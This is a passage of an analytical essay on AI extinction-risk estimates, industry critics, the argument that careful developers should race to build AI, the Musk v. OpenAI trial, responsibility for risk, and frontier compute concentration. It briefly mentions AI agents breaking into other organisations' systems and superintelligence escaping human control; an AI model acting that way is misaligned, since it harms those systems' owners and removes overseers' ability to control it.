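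The conditions attached to the estimate are also unclear. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and that his 10% applies to a future without proper safeguards. Hubinger's post doesn't include that condition. If the 10% did depend on it, the overall risk would be smaller, because developers might install the safeguards. Hubinger's estimate also covers a decade, more than twice the period in Coxon's warning, although he said Coxon was correct.

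The estimates aren't independent. In June 2024 Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was less. His public figure already reflects other people's opinions, so averaging it with their estimates would count those opinions twice.

Changes in the estimates over time are also hard to interpret. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano, speaking for himself and not for the board, told a podcast in November that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This may be a big increase from 4%. It may also be no increase, because someone who still believed 4% could say the same thing: 4% is four times 1%, but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He did mention new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI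 and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

Some critics want people to stop giving numbers altogether. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. When an alignment lead says "10%", the public assumes there is a calculation behind it. Christiano more or less concedes this, describing his own figures as subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) takes a middle position that seems right. Researchers can study mechanisms and ask experts for their judgement without any past cases, but forecasters should state their assumptions and say what evidence would change the forecast. Very few of the figures in the table come with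 either the assumptions or that evidence, so they show little more than that these people think the danger is far from negligible.

In a survey, at least everyone answers the same questions. The largest one, by Katja Grace and colleagues, was answered in late 2023 by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, a much broader group than the staff of a few companies. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The mean was about 14%, because a minority gave very high answers. The typical respondent was therefore less worried than Hubinger, even though the question covered a period ten times as long, but did not dismiss the danger.

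The survey also shows how unreliable such numbers are. The median rose to 10% when respondents were asked specifically about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording alone seems to have changed the answers a lot. The survey is also three years old, and most of the progress that alarmed Christiano came later.

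### The people who disagree

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the worries "made up" in September 2026, according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). In Paris in June 2025, he accused Amodei of believing that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang also argued that safe technology comes from developing it in the open, where others can check it. That is a fair point about who should build AI and how, but it does not show that people could control a superintelligence. Nvidia also sells chips to most of the companies in question, so a slowdown would cost it money.

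**Yann LeCun** is harder to dismiss. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a start-up in late 2025. In 2024 he called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." He argues that models trained mainly on text lack a real understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, so they won't lead to superintelligence. He also argues that people want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and that intelligence alone doesn't create this desire. In his view, engineers can therefore build very capable machines that pursue the goals they are given within fixed limits.

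LeCun's technical argument has held up poorly, because models now produce hundreds of pieces of original mathematics and carry out long tasks that need planning, although he could still be right that something is missing. His argument about motives is better, and it is where he and Christiano really disagree. Christiano thinks a machine could be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone, because almost any goal, if the machine wanted it badly enough, would make human interference a nuisance. LeCun would reply that engineers will specify the goals properly. At present they reward behaviour and hope that the right goals result, so recent cases of agents breaking into other organisations' systems count against him.

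**Zuckerberg** called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. By January 2025 he was saying that the danger lies in AI having a single owner. He liked the theory that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it", and said the best way to keep it under control was to spread it widely, partly through open-source models. He was more cautious in his July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, acknowledging "novel safety concerns" and saying Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He no longer dismisses the risk, but he still talks about it much less than Altman or Amodei do. Wide distribution is a sensible answer to the fear that one group will seize power. It does nothing about misalignment, because a system that nobody can control doesn't become safer when more people own it.

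Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Pillay she found it odd that some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways people never thought of, but not to escape the controls people devise.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many critics think the leaders' warnings are a form of advertising. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a machine that could destroy everyone is also worth a massive share of society's resources. The charge dates back at least to the 2023 statement, which the linguist Emily Bender said looked like "a media stunt" that "paints their tech as way more powerful and effective than it is", according to Vice's *AI CEOs say AI poses risk of extinction*. She was still making the argument in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,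 Faculty Associate says* quoted her on the industry's "unsubstantiated claims of power".

The companies do have a motive. When Hubinger wrote his post, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Coxon's resignation was also less spontaneous than it looked. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, so somebody had arranged the timing.

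Warnings about AI began with people who had none to sell, which is evidence that the fear wasn't invented as marketing. Turing's warning dates from 1951 and Wiener's from less than a decade later, as ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts. Musk called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014, more than a year before he co-founded OpenAI. In 2017, four years before he started Anthropic, Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity. Altman's 2015 warning is weaker evidence, because he was already discussing a new AI lab with Musk by that May.

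Warnings from people who have left the companies are better evidence, because former staff have no reason to promote their old employer's products. Most of them criticize the employer as they give the warning, though they can gain attention and new careers from it. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hinton left Google to speak freely. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, wrote after leaving that its leadership understood that superintelligence could kill everyone.

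Many sellers of AI don't use danger as a selling point. Pichai said at a Paris summit in 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI". A defender of the marketing theory could reply that fear helps start-ups, which need investors to believe in a product that doesn't exist yet. That may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic talk about the danger so freely. But it doesn't explain why an alignment lead would announce, just before a share sale, that his company had no plan for controlling the AI it was trying to build. An admission like that deserves more trust than the same company's assurance that its safeguards are strong.

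In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes the staff at their word and is appalled that they keep working. Their reasons should be considered separately, but continuing to work doesn't prove that they are lying, because people often do things they believe are dangerous.

**The charge of distraction** doesn't depend on whether anyone is lying. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), the Intercept columnist Natasha Lennard declines to guess what the executives believe, but argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms that AI already does. She notes that the September warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines, and that the people who profit from AI would probably also profit from spending on AI safety.

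Lennard is right that the talk is convenient, but her own examples suggest that it doesn't work very well as a distraction. Opposition to data centres grew during years of extinction warnings, and AI shares fell in the days after the latest ones. Coxon's posts immediately led members of Congress to ask for more regulation, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Present harms may still get less attention than they deserve.

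**The charge about regulation** has more evidence behind it. The Nation pointed out that Altman proposed limiting AI development to firms with the resources to invest in safety, which would protect companies like his, while threatening to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned rules. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes how Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the 2023 statement that September and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped design. It reports that months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The sequence doesn't show that the statement caused that push. France and Germany were also trying to protect their own AI companies at the time.

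OpenAI's later conduct fits the critics' account better. In 2024 it opposed the California safety bill that the governor then vetoed, even though the bill dealt with the kind of catastrophe its chief executive had warned about. But AI leaders disagreed about the bill. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A person can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that hurt competitors more. It is reasonable to believe that these leaders are afraid and still check who would benefit from the laws they favor.

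## Why do people who fear this technology build it, and does their reason hold?

Fear of AI helped to create several of the companies that now build it. OpenAI's founders were afraid of what Google might do with DeepMind, Anthropic's founders had lost confidence in OpenAI, and Elon Musk started xAI because he distrusted both Google and OpenAI. Each time, the reasoning was roughly that somebody was going to build AI, so it should be somebody careful.

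### From DeepMind to xAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already thought the technology might be deadly, and in 2011 he called it his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Few investors took human-level AI seriously at the time, and some of those who did were afraid of it. Musk invested and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the field. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of stopping AI development altogether, with helping DeepMind get funded. Google bought the company in 2014.

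OpenAI began with an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent a plan in which a foundation would own the technology and five people, including the two of them, would decide how to use it for the good of the world. OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit.

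Musk told a court in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). People revise their accounts of their motives after ten years, especially in a lawsuit, but his private emails from the time are consistent with his account. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

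The founders' original remedy was to share AI widely, so that no company or person controlled it. Their commitment to this began to weaken within weeks. In January 2016 someone warned Musk by email that publishing everything might make the danger worse. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research chief, agreed that an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use open research to build an unsafe system. He wrote that as AI got closer, it would "make sense to start being less open", and Musk agreed.

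OpenAI's next problem was money. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in the end. A nonprofit was unlikely to raise that much. The same month Musk sent his colleagues a news story about China's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", which was perhaps "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman agreed completely and proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some unknown later date, into a government project.

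The founders then fell out over who would be in charge. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He argued that since Musk feared Hassabis might create one, it was a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could do the same. Musk left the board in 2018. Altman testified that Musk had lost faith that OpenAI would ever be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

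Dario Amodei, who had led the research behind GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with six other senior people and founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted to run a company with a different approach to safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes their theory that a company that built AI carefully could lower the risk from the whole industry, as well as from its own models.

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He said in 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen whether or not he took part.

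### Musk v. OpenAI

Most of these emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He had given the nonprofit at least $38 million. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust, the for-profit structure ended and Altman removed.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year limit for bringing his claims (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to run it for the benefit of humanity. Musk said he would appeal (The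 Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)).

Each side accused the other of wanting personal control over AGI. Altman testified that he and the others started OpenAI partly because they thought nobody should control AGI alone, "no matter how good their intents are", as reported by Fortune (2026). He said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* adds that Musk agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017 and that talks ended when the others refused him full control.

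That is OpenAI's version, but the documents support part of it. In a July 2017 text message, Brockman wrote that Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Notes from that August list one condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not negotiate: nobody could have absolute control of AGI. Altman, as a witness, also had a stake in the outcome, and two former board members testified to concerns about his truthfulness.

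Musk's own conduct was awkward for his case. He told the court that humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by keeping it from people who wanted to profit from it, and later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). With the jury out of the room, the judge remarked that "despite these risks" Musk was building a company "in the exact same space".

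The emails are further evidence that the founders' fear was genuine, because they expressed it in private too. But the emails also show rivalry and a wish to be in charge almost from the start. Someone who wants to save the world from a rival's AI will often do the same things as someone who just wants to beat that rival, and the founders may not have known which motive was stronger.

### The argument for building

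Stripped of personalities, the founders' reasoning is short:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not I do.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely.
3. So a careful person who is able to build it should.

The conclusion applies only to people who really are more careful than their competitors, and every founder thinks he is. Altman thought he was more careful than Google, Amodei thought he was more careful than OpenAI, and Musk thought he was more careful than both. They can't all have been right about how they compare with each other.

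*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains why mistakes are likely when several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone. Suppose ten groups estimate how much safer they would make the race, and each enters if its estimate looks good. Some will guess too high and some too low. The groups that enter will mostly be those that guessed too high, so the industry fills with people who overrate their own carefulness, even if the average group judges itself correctly.

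Amodei adds to the argument what he calls a "Race to the Top". In this race, a company publishes its safety methods and others adopt them. Its good practices also attract the best staff, and rivals have to match those practices to compete for people. Amodei says this differs from "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he also admits "a real tension", because a company can set an example more effectively when it leads, and "being ahead also accelerates the field".

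### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate that tension. Suppose that whoever first builds a superintelligence determines what happens next, for good or ill. The risk of catastrophe is *r* if the existing companies get there first and *s* if the careful newcomer does. The newcomer has a probability *p* of being first, but by joining the race it makes the others hurry, which raises their risk by *d*.

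If the newcomer stays out, the total risk is simply *r*. If it enters, the total is:

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (*r* + *d*)

Entry therefore lowers the risk only if:

*d* < *p*(*r* − *s*) / (1 − *p*)

If *r* = 10%, *s* = 5% and *p* = 30%, the limit is 0.3 × 5 / 0.7, or about 2.1 percentage points. If the newcomer's arrival raises the others' risk by one point, to 11%, total risk falls from 10% to 9.2%. If it raises their risk by three points, total risk rises to 10.6%, even though the newcomer's own system is only half as dangerous as its rivals' were before it arrived.

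The limit changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Newcomer's own risk (*s*) | Chance of arriving first (*p*) | Most it can add to others' risk (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 30% | 2.1 points |
| 5% | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 8% | 30% | 0.9 points |

A careful company has more room if it is likely to win, so it has a reason to try hard to win. But trying hard makes everyone else hurry, and it may also make the company less careful. If the company's own risk rises from 5% to 8%, it loses more than half of its room.

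The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. The most important one in Amodei's favour is that the other developers may copy the newcomer's safety methods. If the newcomer's entry raises their risk by three points but copying lowers it by two, the net increase is one point and entry is worthwhile again. If copying lowers the risk by more than the added hurry raises it, the newcomer does good even when it has no chance of arriving first.

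The case for entering the race is also stronger if the first company to build AGI settles the outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the Oakland court that this company would have a big and growing lead. He also called the "winner take all" struggle a threat to humanity in itself. But if the careful company wins and the others build their systems anyway, the world runs a 5% risk and then a 10% risk, a combined 14.5%, which is worse than if the careful company had never existed. Its early arrival helps only if it changes what happens later, for example by persuading the others to stop or by providing a defence. Amodei expects it to provide a defence, because he thinks well-made AI will be among the best tools against AI that someone built carelessly or uses maliciously.

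The example also compares entry with doing nothing, but a talented researcher has other options, such as joining the most careful existing company, working for a government or campaigning for rules. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI before it did. Nobody has yet invoked that promise, although at least two of OpenAI's rivals would now describe themselves as safety-minded and close to AGI.

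### Did rivals copy the safety work?

Amodei's evidence that other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices is an anecdote about recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of these practices, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is well placed to know, but he also has an obvious interest in the answer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but argues that candidates who want a job at Anthropic know what it hopes to hear, so they may exaggerate how much they care and lead the rival to misjudge what matters to recruits.

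Published safety frameworks are better evidence, because they have spread roughly as they should in a race to the top. Anthropic published the first by a major developer in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, the month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to have one. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed in 2025.

It isn't clear how much credit Anthropic deserves, though. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea, and the British government had been pressing companies to publish their safety policies before it hosted a summit in November 2023. Embedded evaluators may be spreading in a similar way. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them and asked governments to require the same of other companies. By November, he reports, a White House accord was recommending similar steps across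 the industry.

Companies copied the escape clauses as well. Since 2024, Anthropic's framework has allowed weaker safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These clauses are understandable, because a company that holds back alone may achieve little. But if every company promises to be only as careful as the least careful one, copying no longer does much to lower the risk.

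Developers copy technical methods more readily than promises. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Legg and Amodei, showed how to train an AI system from human preferences. People repeatedly picked the better of two short clips of the system's behaviour, and it learned to predict and satisfy their choices. The researchers wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down, which is a safety problem. Every major developer now uses some descendant of the method. It made models better behaved, and it also turned them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. So the most widely copied piece of safety research probably did more than almost anything else to speed up the race, and a formula with separate terms for copying and hurrying doesn't capture that very well.

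### Did the new companies speed up the race?

OpenAI almost certainly made Google move faster on AI. In 2015 Altman and Musk had worried about the power of Google, which was then in no great hurry to sell AI. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but was reluctant to release it, partly for fear of embarrassing itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Two months later Google merged its two main AI labs under Hassabis.

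Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose not to release it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This restraint probably cost it a great deal of money. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, which helped to push them into launching ChatGPT. A careful company may therefore make its rivals hurry even while it holds its own product back.

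Anthropic no longer holds back in that way. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is "currently winning that AI race". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example puts pressure on other companies to match its models as well as its safety practices. He thinks safety practices at the leading companies are still far from good enough, which makes competing on both a bad deal, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

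xAI's effect on the others is harder to see, because it has rarely led. Its history does show one way in which a leader helps those behind it. Musk seemed to admit in court that xAI "partly" trains its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, and suggested that all AI companies do this to their competitors (TIME (2026)). If so, every improvement that a careful company sells also becomes training material for less careful ones. The careful company can limit this by keeping its best models to itself, but then it earns less and sets a less visible example.

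None of this gives a number for *d*. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's models, without OpenAI's help, and chips would have improved anyway. Still, in the worked example, only about two points of extra risk cancelled the benefit of a company half as dangerous as its rivals. Nobody who claims that a new developer made the world safer has shown that it added less risk than that through its effect on the others.

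### Would somebody worse have built it anyway?

The claim that "somebody will build it" is much stronger today than when Altman first relied on it. In 2015 he and Musk were worried mainly about one company, Google. Now there are about nine serious developers in two countries. Asked about OpenAI's troubles in May 2026, the law professor Carl Tobias told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI would probably continue "even if it isn't OpenAI", and he is plainly right. But AI now looks inevitable partly because people who already thought it was founded several of these companies.

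Karpf, who studies what technology executives write, rejects the premise: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation changes where the money is. Human cloning is one precedent. Scientists have probably been able to attempt it for many years, but almost none of them do, because dozens of countries forbid it and their colleagues would be appalled. AI is a harder case because it is far more profitable. Even if superintelligence is going to arrive eventually, a company that brings it forward by three years has still done something important.

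The "somebody worse" has also changed. It was Google for OpenAI and OpenAI for Anthropic, and now it is usually China. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," Amodei writes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic as a "middle way" between leaving AI to such states and building it recklessly fast.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". It isn't obvious how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. The argument from China is weak here because, although it matters a lot who owns the system if the danger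 is a seizure of power, it matters for loss of control only if some owners are more careful than others, and American owners won't necessarily be the more careful ones.

The American lead is also an argument for caution. Amodei now argues that democracies are far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. If they are right, China is a reason to keep some lead, but it doesn't justify every American company going as fast as it can.

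### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think comparing careful and careless companies is a mistake. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that nobody understands AI well enough to give a superintelligence the goals its makers want, so it will kill everyone whoever builds it. On their view, *r* and *s* in the worked example are both close to 100%. If the careless company's risk is 99% and the careful one's is 98%, a careful newcomer with a 30% chance of winning does more harm than good if it adds more than about 0.4 points to the others' risk. In such a world, a newcomer mostly uses up the time in which people might have stopped the race.

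Advocates of an international ban answer "somebody else will do it" by saying that governments must stop everyone. They don't expect one company to save the world by closing. Their position is consistent and avoids the usual objection that stopping would just hand AI to worse people, but it depends on governments agreeing to the ban and enforcing it.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he adds. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of superintelligence. He thinks extra time is worth having now because researchers can learn from how today's more capable models misbehave.

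The two sides mainly disagree about *s*. Amodei says that with the right choices people can make the risk "very small", and if he is right, it makes sense to want careful people in front. Mowshowitz fairly complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei's head of alignment science said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and without one it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that the risk is very small. But Yudkowsky and Soares are extremely confident about machines nobody has seen, and a risk of 10% or 20% would fit the evidence as well as their estimate does.

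Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a company that takes away a year or two at this stage does a lot of harm, much more than one that sped things up in 2023, when by his account there was little to learn. This is uncomfortable for Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI in 2023 but is in front in 2026. Amodei has drawn roughly this conclusion himself and now asks the whole industry to slow down, but Umoh (2026) observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits he proposes depend on coordination, not on Anthropic acting alone.

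### Is "someone else would do it" an excuse?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. For example, an arms dealer might sell weapons to a brutal government, knowing that another dealer would sell the same weapons the next day. If the results would be identical, refusing seems to help nobody. Glover takes this argument seriously, but he insists on checking whether the results would be identical. Both refusing and going along can influence other people, and these effects can build on each other.

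AI developers are badly placed to use the excuse that they make no difference, because they argue that they make a big one. Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that the industry behaves better because the company is in it. If he is right, Anthropic isn't replaceable, and it is responsible for the hurry it causes as well as the safety it adds. A mediocre company that makes everything a little worse could more honestly say that it makes no difference, but it couldn't claim to be helping.

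Glover's best-known example is about people whose contribution to a harm seems too small to matter. A hundred hungry bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they return, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers end up just as hungry as the week before. Glover concludes that when harm adds up in this way, each person is responsible for their share of the total, even if it is made up of tiny pieces.

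The same calculation applies to an employee of an AI company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company of 2,000 people raises the risk of human extinction by two percentage points. Each employee's equal share is a thousandth of a point, or an average of 80,000 deaths in a population of eight billion. If the company instead lowers the risk by two points, each employee can claim to have saved as many lives. This calculation doesn't establish whether the company raises or lowers the risk, but either share is large enough that "I'm only one engineer" is a poor reason for not trying to find out.

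### How the blame divides

In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems to have made it, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He thought two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation, were incomplete because they let individuals off too easily. He asked instead what each person contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted otherwise. In his view, people were still responsible even if somebody else would have done the same.

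Thompson's questions suggest that the leaders carry the most responsibility. They chose to start or run these companies, they decide how fast to go, and several signed a statement about extinction, so they can't plead ignorance. Competition limits what they can do, but Altman chose to start a rival to Google and Musk chose to start a rival to OpenAI, so they can't blame everything they have done since on their competitors.

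Staff differ greatly in how much responsibility they bear. A few hundred researchers have skills that every company is competing for, and losing them would hurt their employers. These researchers also understand the danger better than almost anyone. An accountant at the same company knows less and is easier to replace, so the accountant is less responsible, though still partly responsible.

**Investors** usually have no say in how a company trains a model, but they can choose which companies to fund and on what terms. **Chip suppliers** sell something that every frontier developer needs. Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls the worries made up. If he is sincerely mistaken, he is less to blame, but not by as much as usual, because so many of his own customers have told him the worries are real and he profits from not believing them.

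Governments have built few of these systems, but only they could make every company in a country stop at once. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, found it odd that for-profit companies run by people like Musk and Altman were developing such an important technology, rather than a government-led project. Officials who heard the warnings and did little are responsible for their inaction, but a company that lobbied for that inaction has no right to use it as an excuse.

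Everyone on this list could be largely responsible for the same catastrophe, because one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. If a government should have stopped a reckless project and didn't, the people who ran the project were no less reckless.

### Leaving or staying

Someone who comes to think the AI company they work for is dangerous can leave or try to change it from inside. Umoh calls these options "exit" and "voice", terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Staying gives access and influence, while leaving gives the freedom to speak, as it did for Jacob Coxon. Umoh adds that the longer someone has taken part, the harder it is to tell whether their dissent is principled or an attempt to clear their name.

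When worried employees leave an AI company, they sometimes start another one, which doesn't normally happen in an industry like chemicals. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded a competitor. Sutskever left and founded Safe Superintelligence, and Leike left for Anthropic. All of them may have had good reasons, but such moves carry knowledge to another developer and can add to the number of companies competing. People who leave to work for a government or an independent testing group, or to speak in public, avoid this problem but usually earn far less.

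Staying also has a trap, which Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation is doing serious public harm, its decent members tell themselves that they must stay to prevent the worst. As the harm grows, they have something worse to prevent, so leaving seems less and less responsible and this reasoning never justifies it. An employee who reasoned this way would stay if they believed there was a 10% chance of disaster, and would feel even more obliged to stay at 50%.

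People who work at these companies can decide in advance what would make them stop, such as a certain result in a safety test or a promise the company breaks. It helps to tell somebody who will remember. Companies can do the same, and their promise to stop building is worth much more if it names the evidence that would trigger it.

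## How concentrated is the ability to build frontier AI?

The effect of one company's restraint depends partly on how many others could build the same system. A frontier developer needs chips, data centres, a great deal of money and the knowledge to train a model. Some of these are much scarcer than others, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of how much compute the largest developers use. The estimates cover research, training and running models for customers. Each is a range that Epoch thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

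| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

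The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

Developers rarely say which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates this from other information. OpenAI is the easiest case because it disclosed how much power its data centres could draw, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s. But many of OpenAI's chips are newer. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts and has the computing power of two and a half H100s. If OpenAI had only GB200s, its fleet would be equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives an estimate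 equivalent to 1.74 million H100s.

To get the range, Epoch repeats the calculation many times with different assumptions. In about one run in ten, for example, it assumes that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch's separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, was 1.64 million, so the main figure is probably about right.

Anthropic's figure is less certain. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic uses a lot of cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which could explain the difference. For Google and Meta, Epoch has to estimate how the parent company divides its chips between its AI lab and other uses, such as choosing what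 to show people on Instagram.

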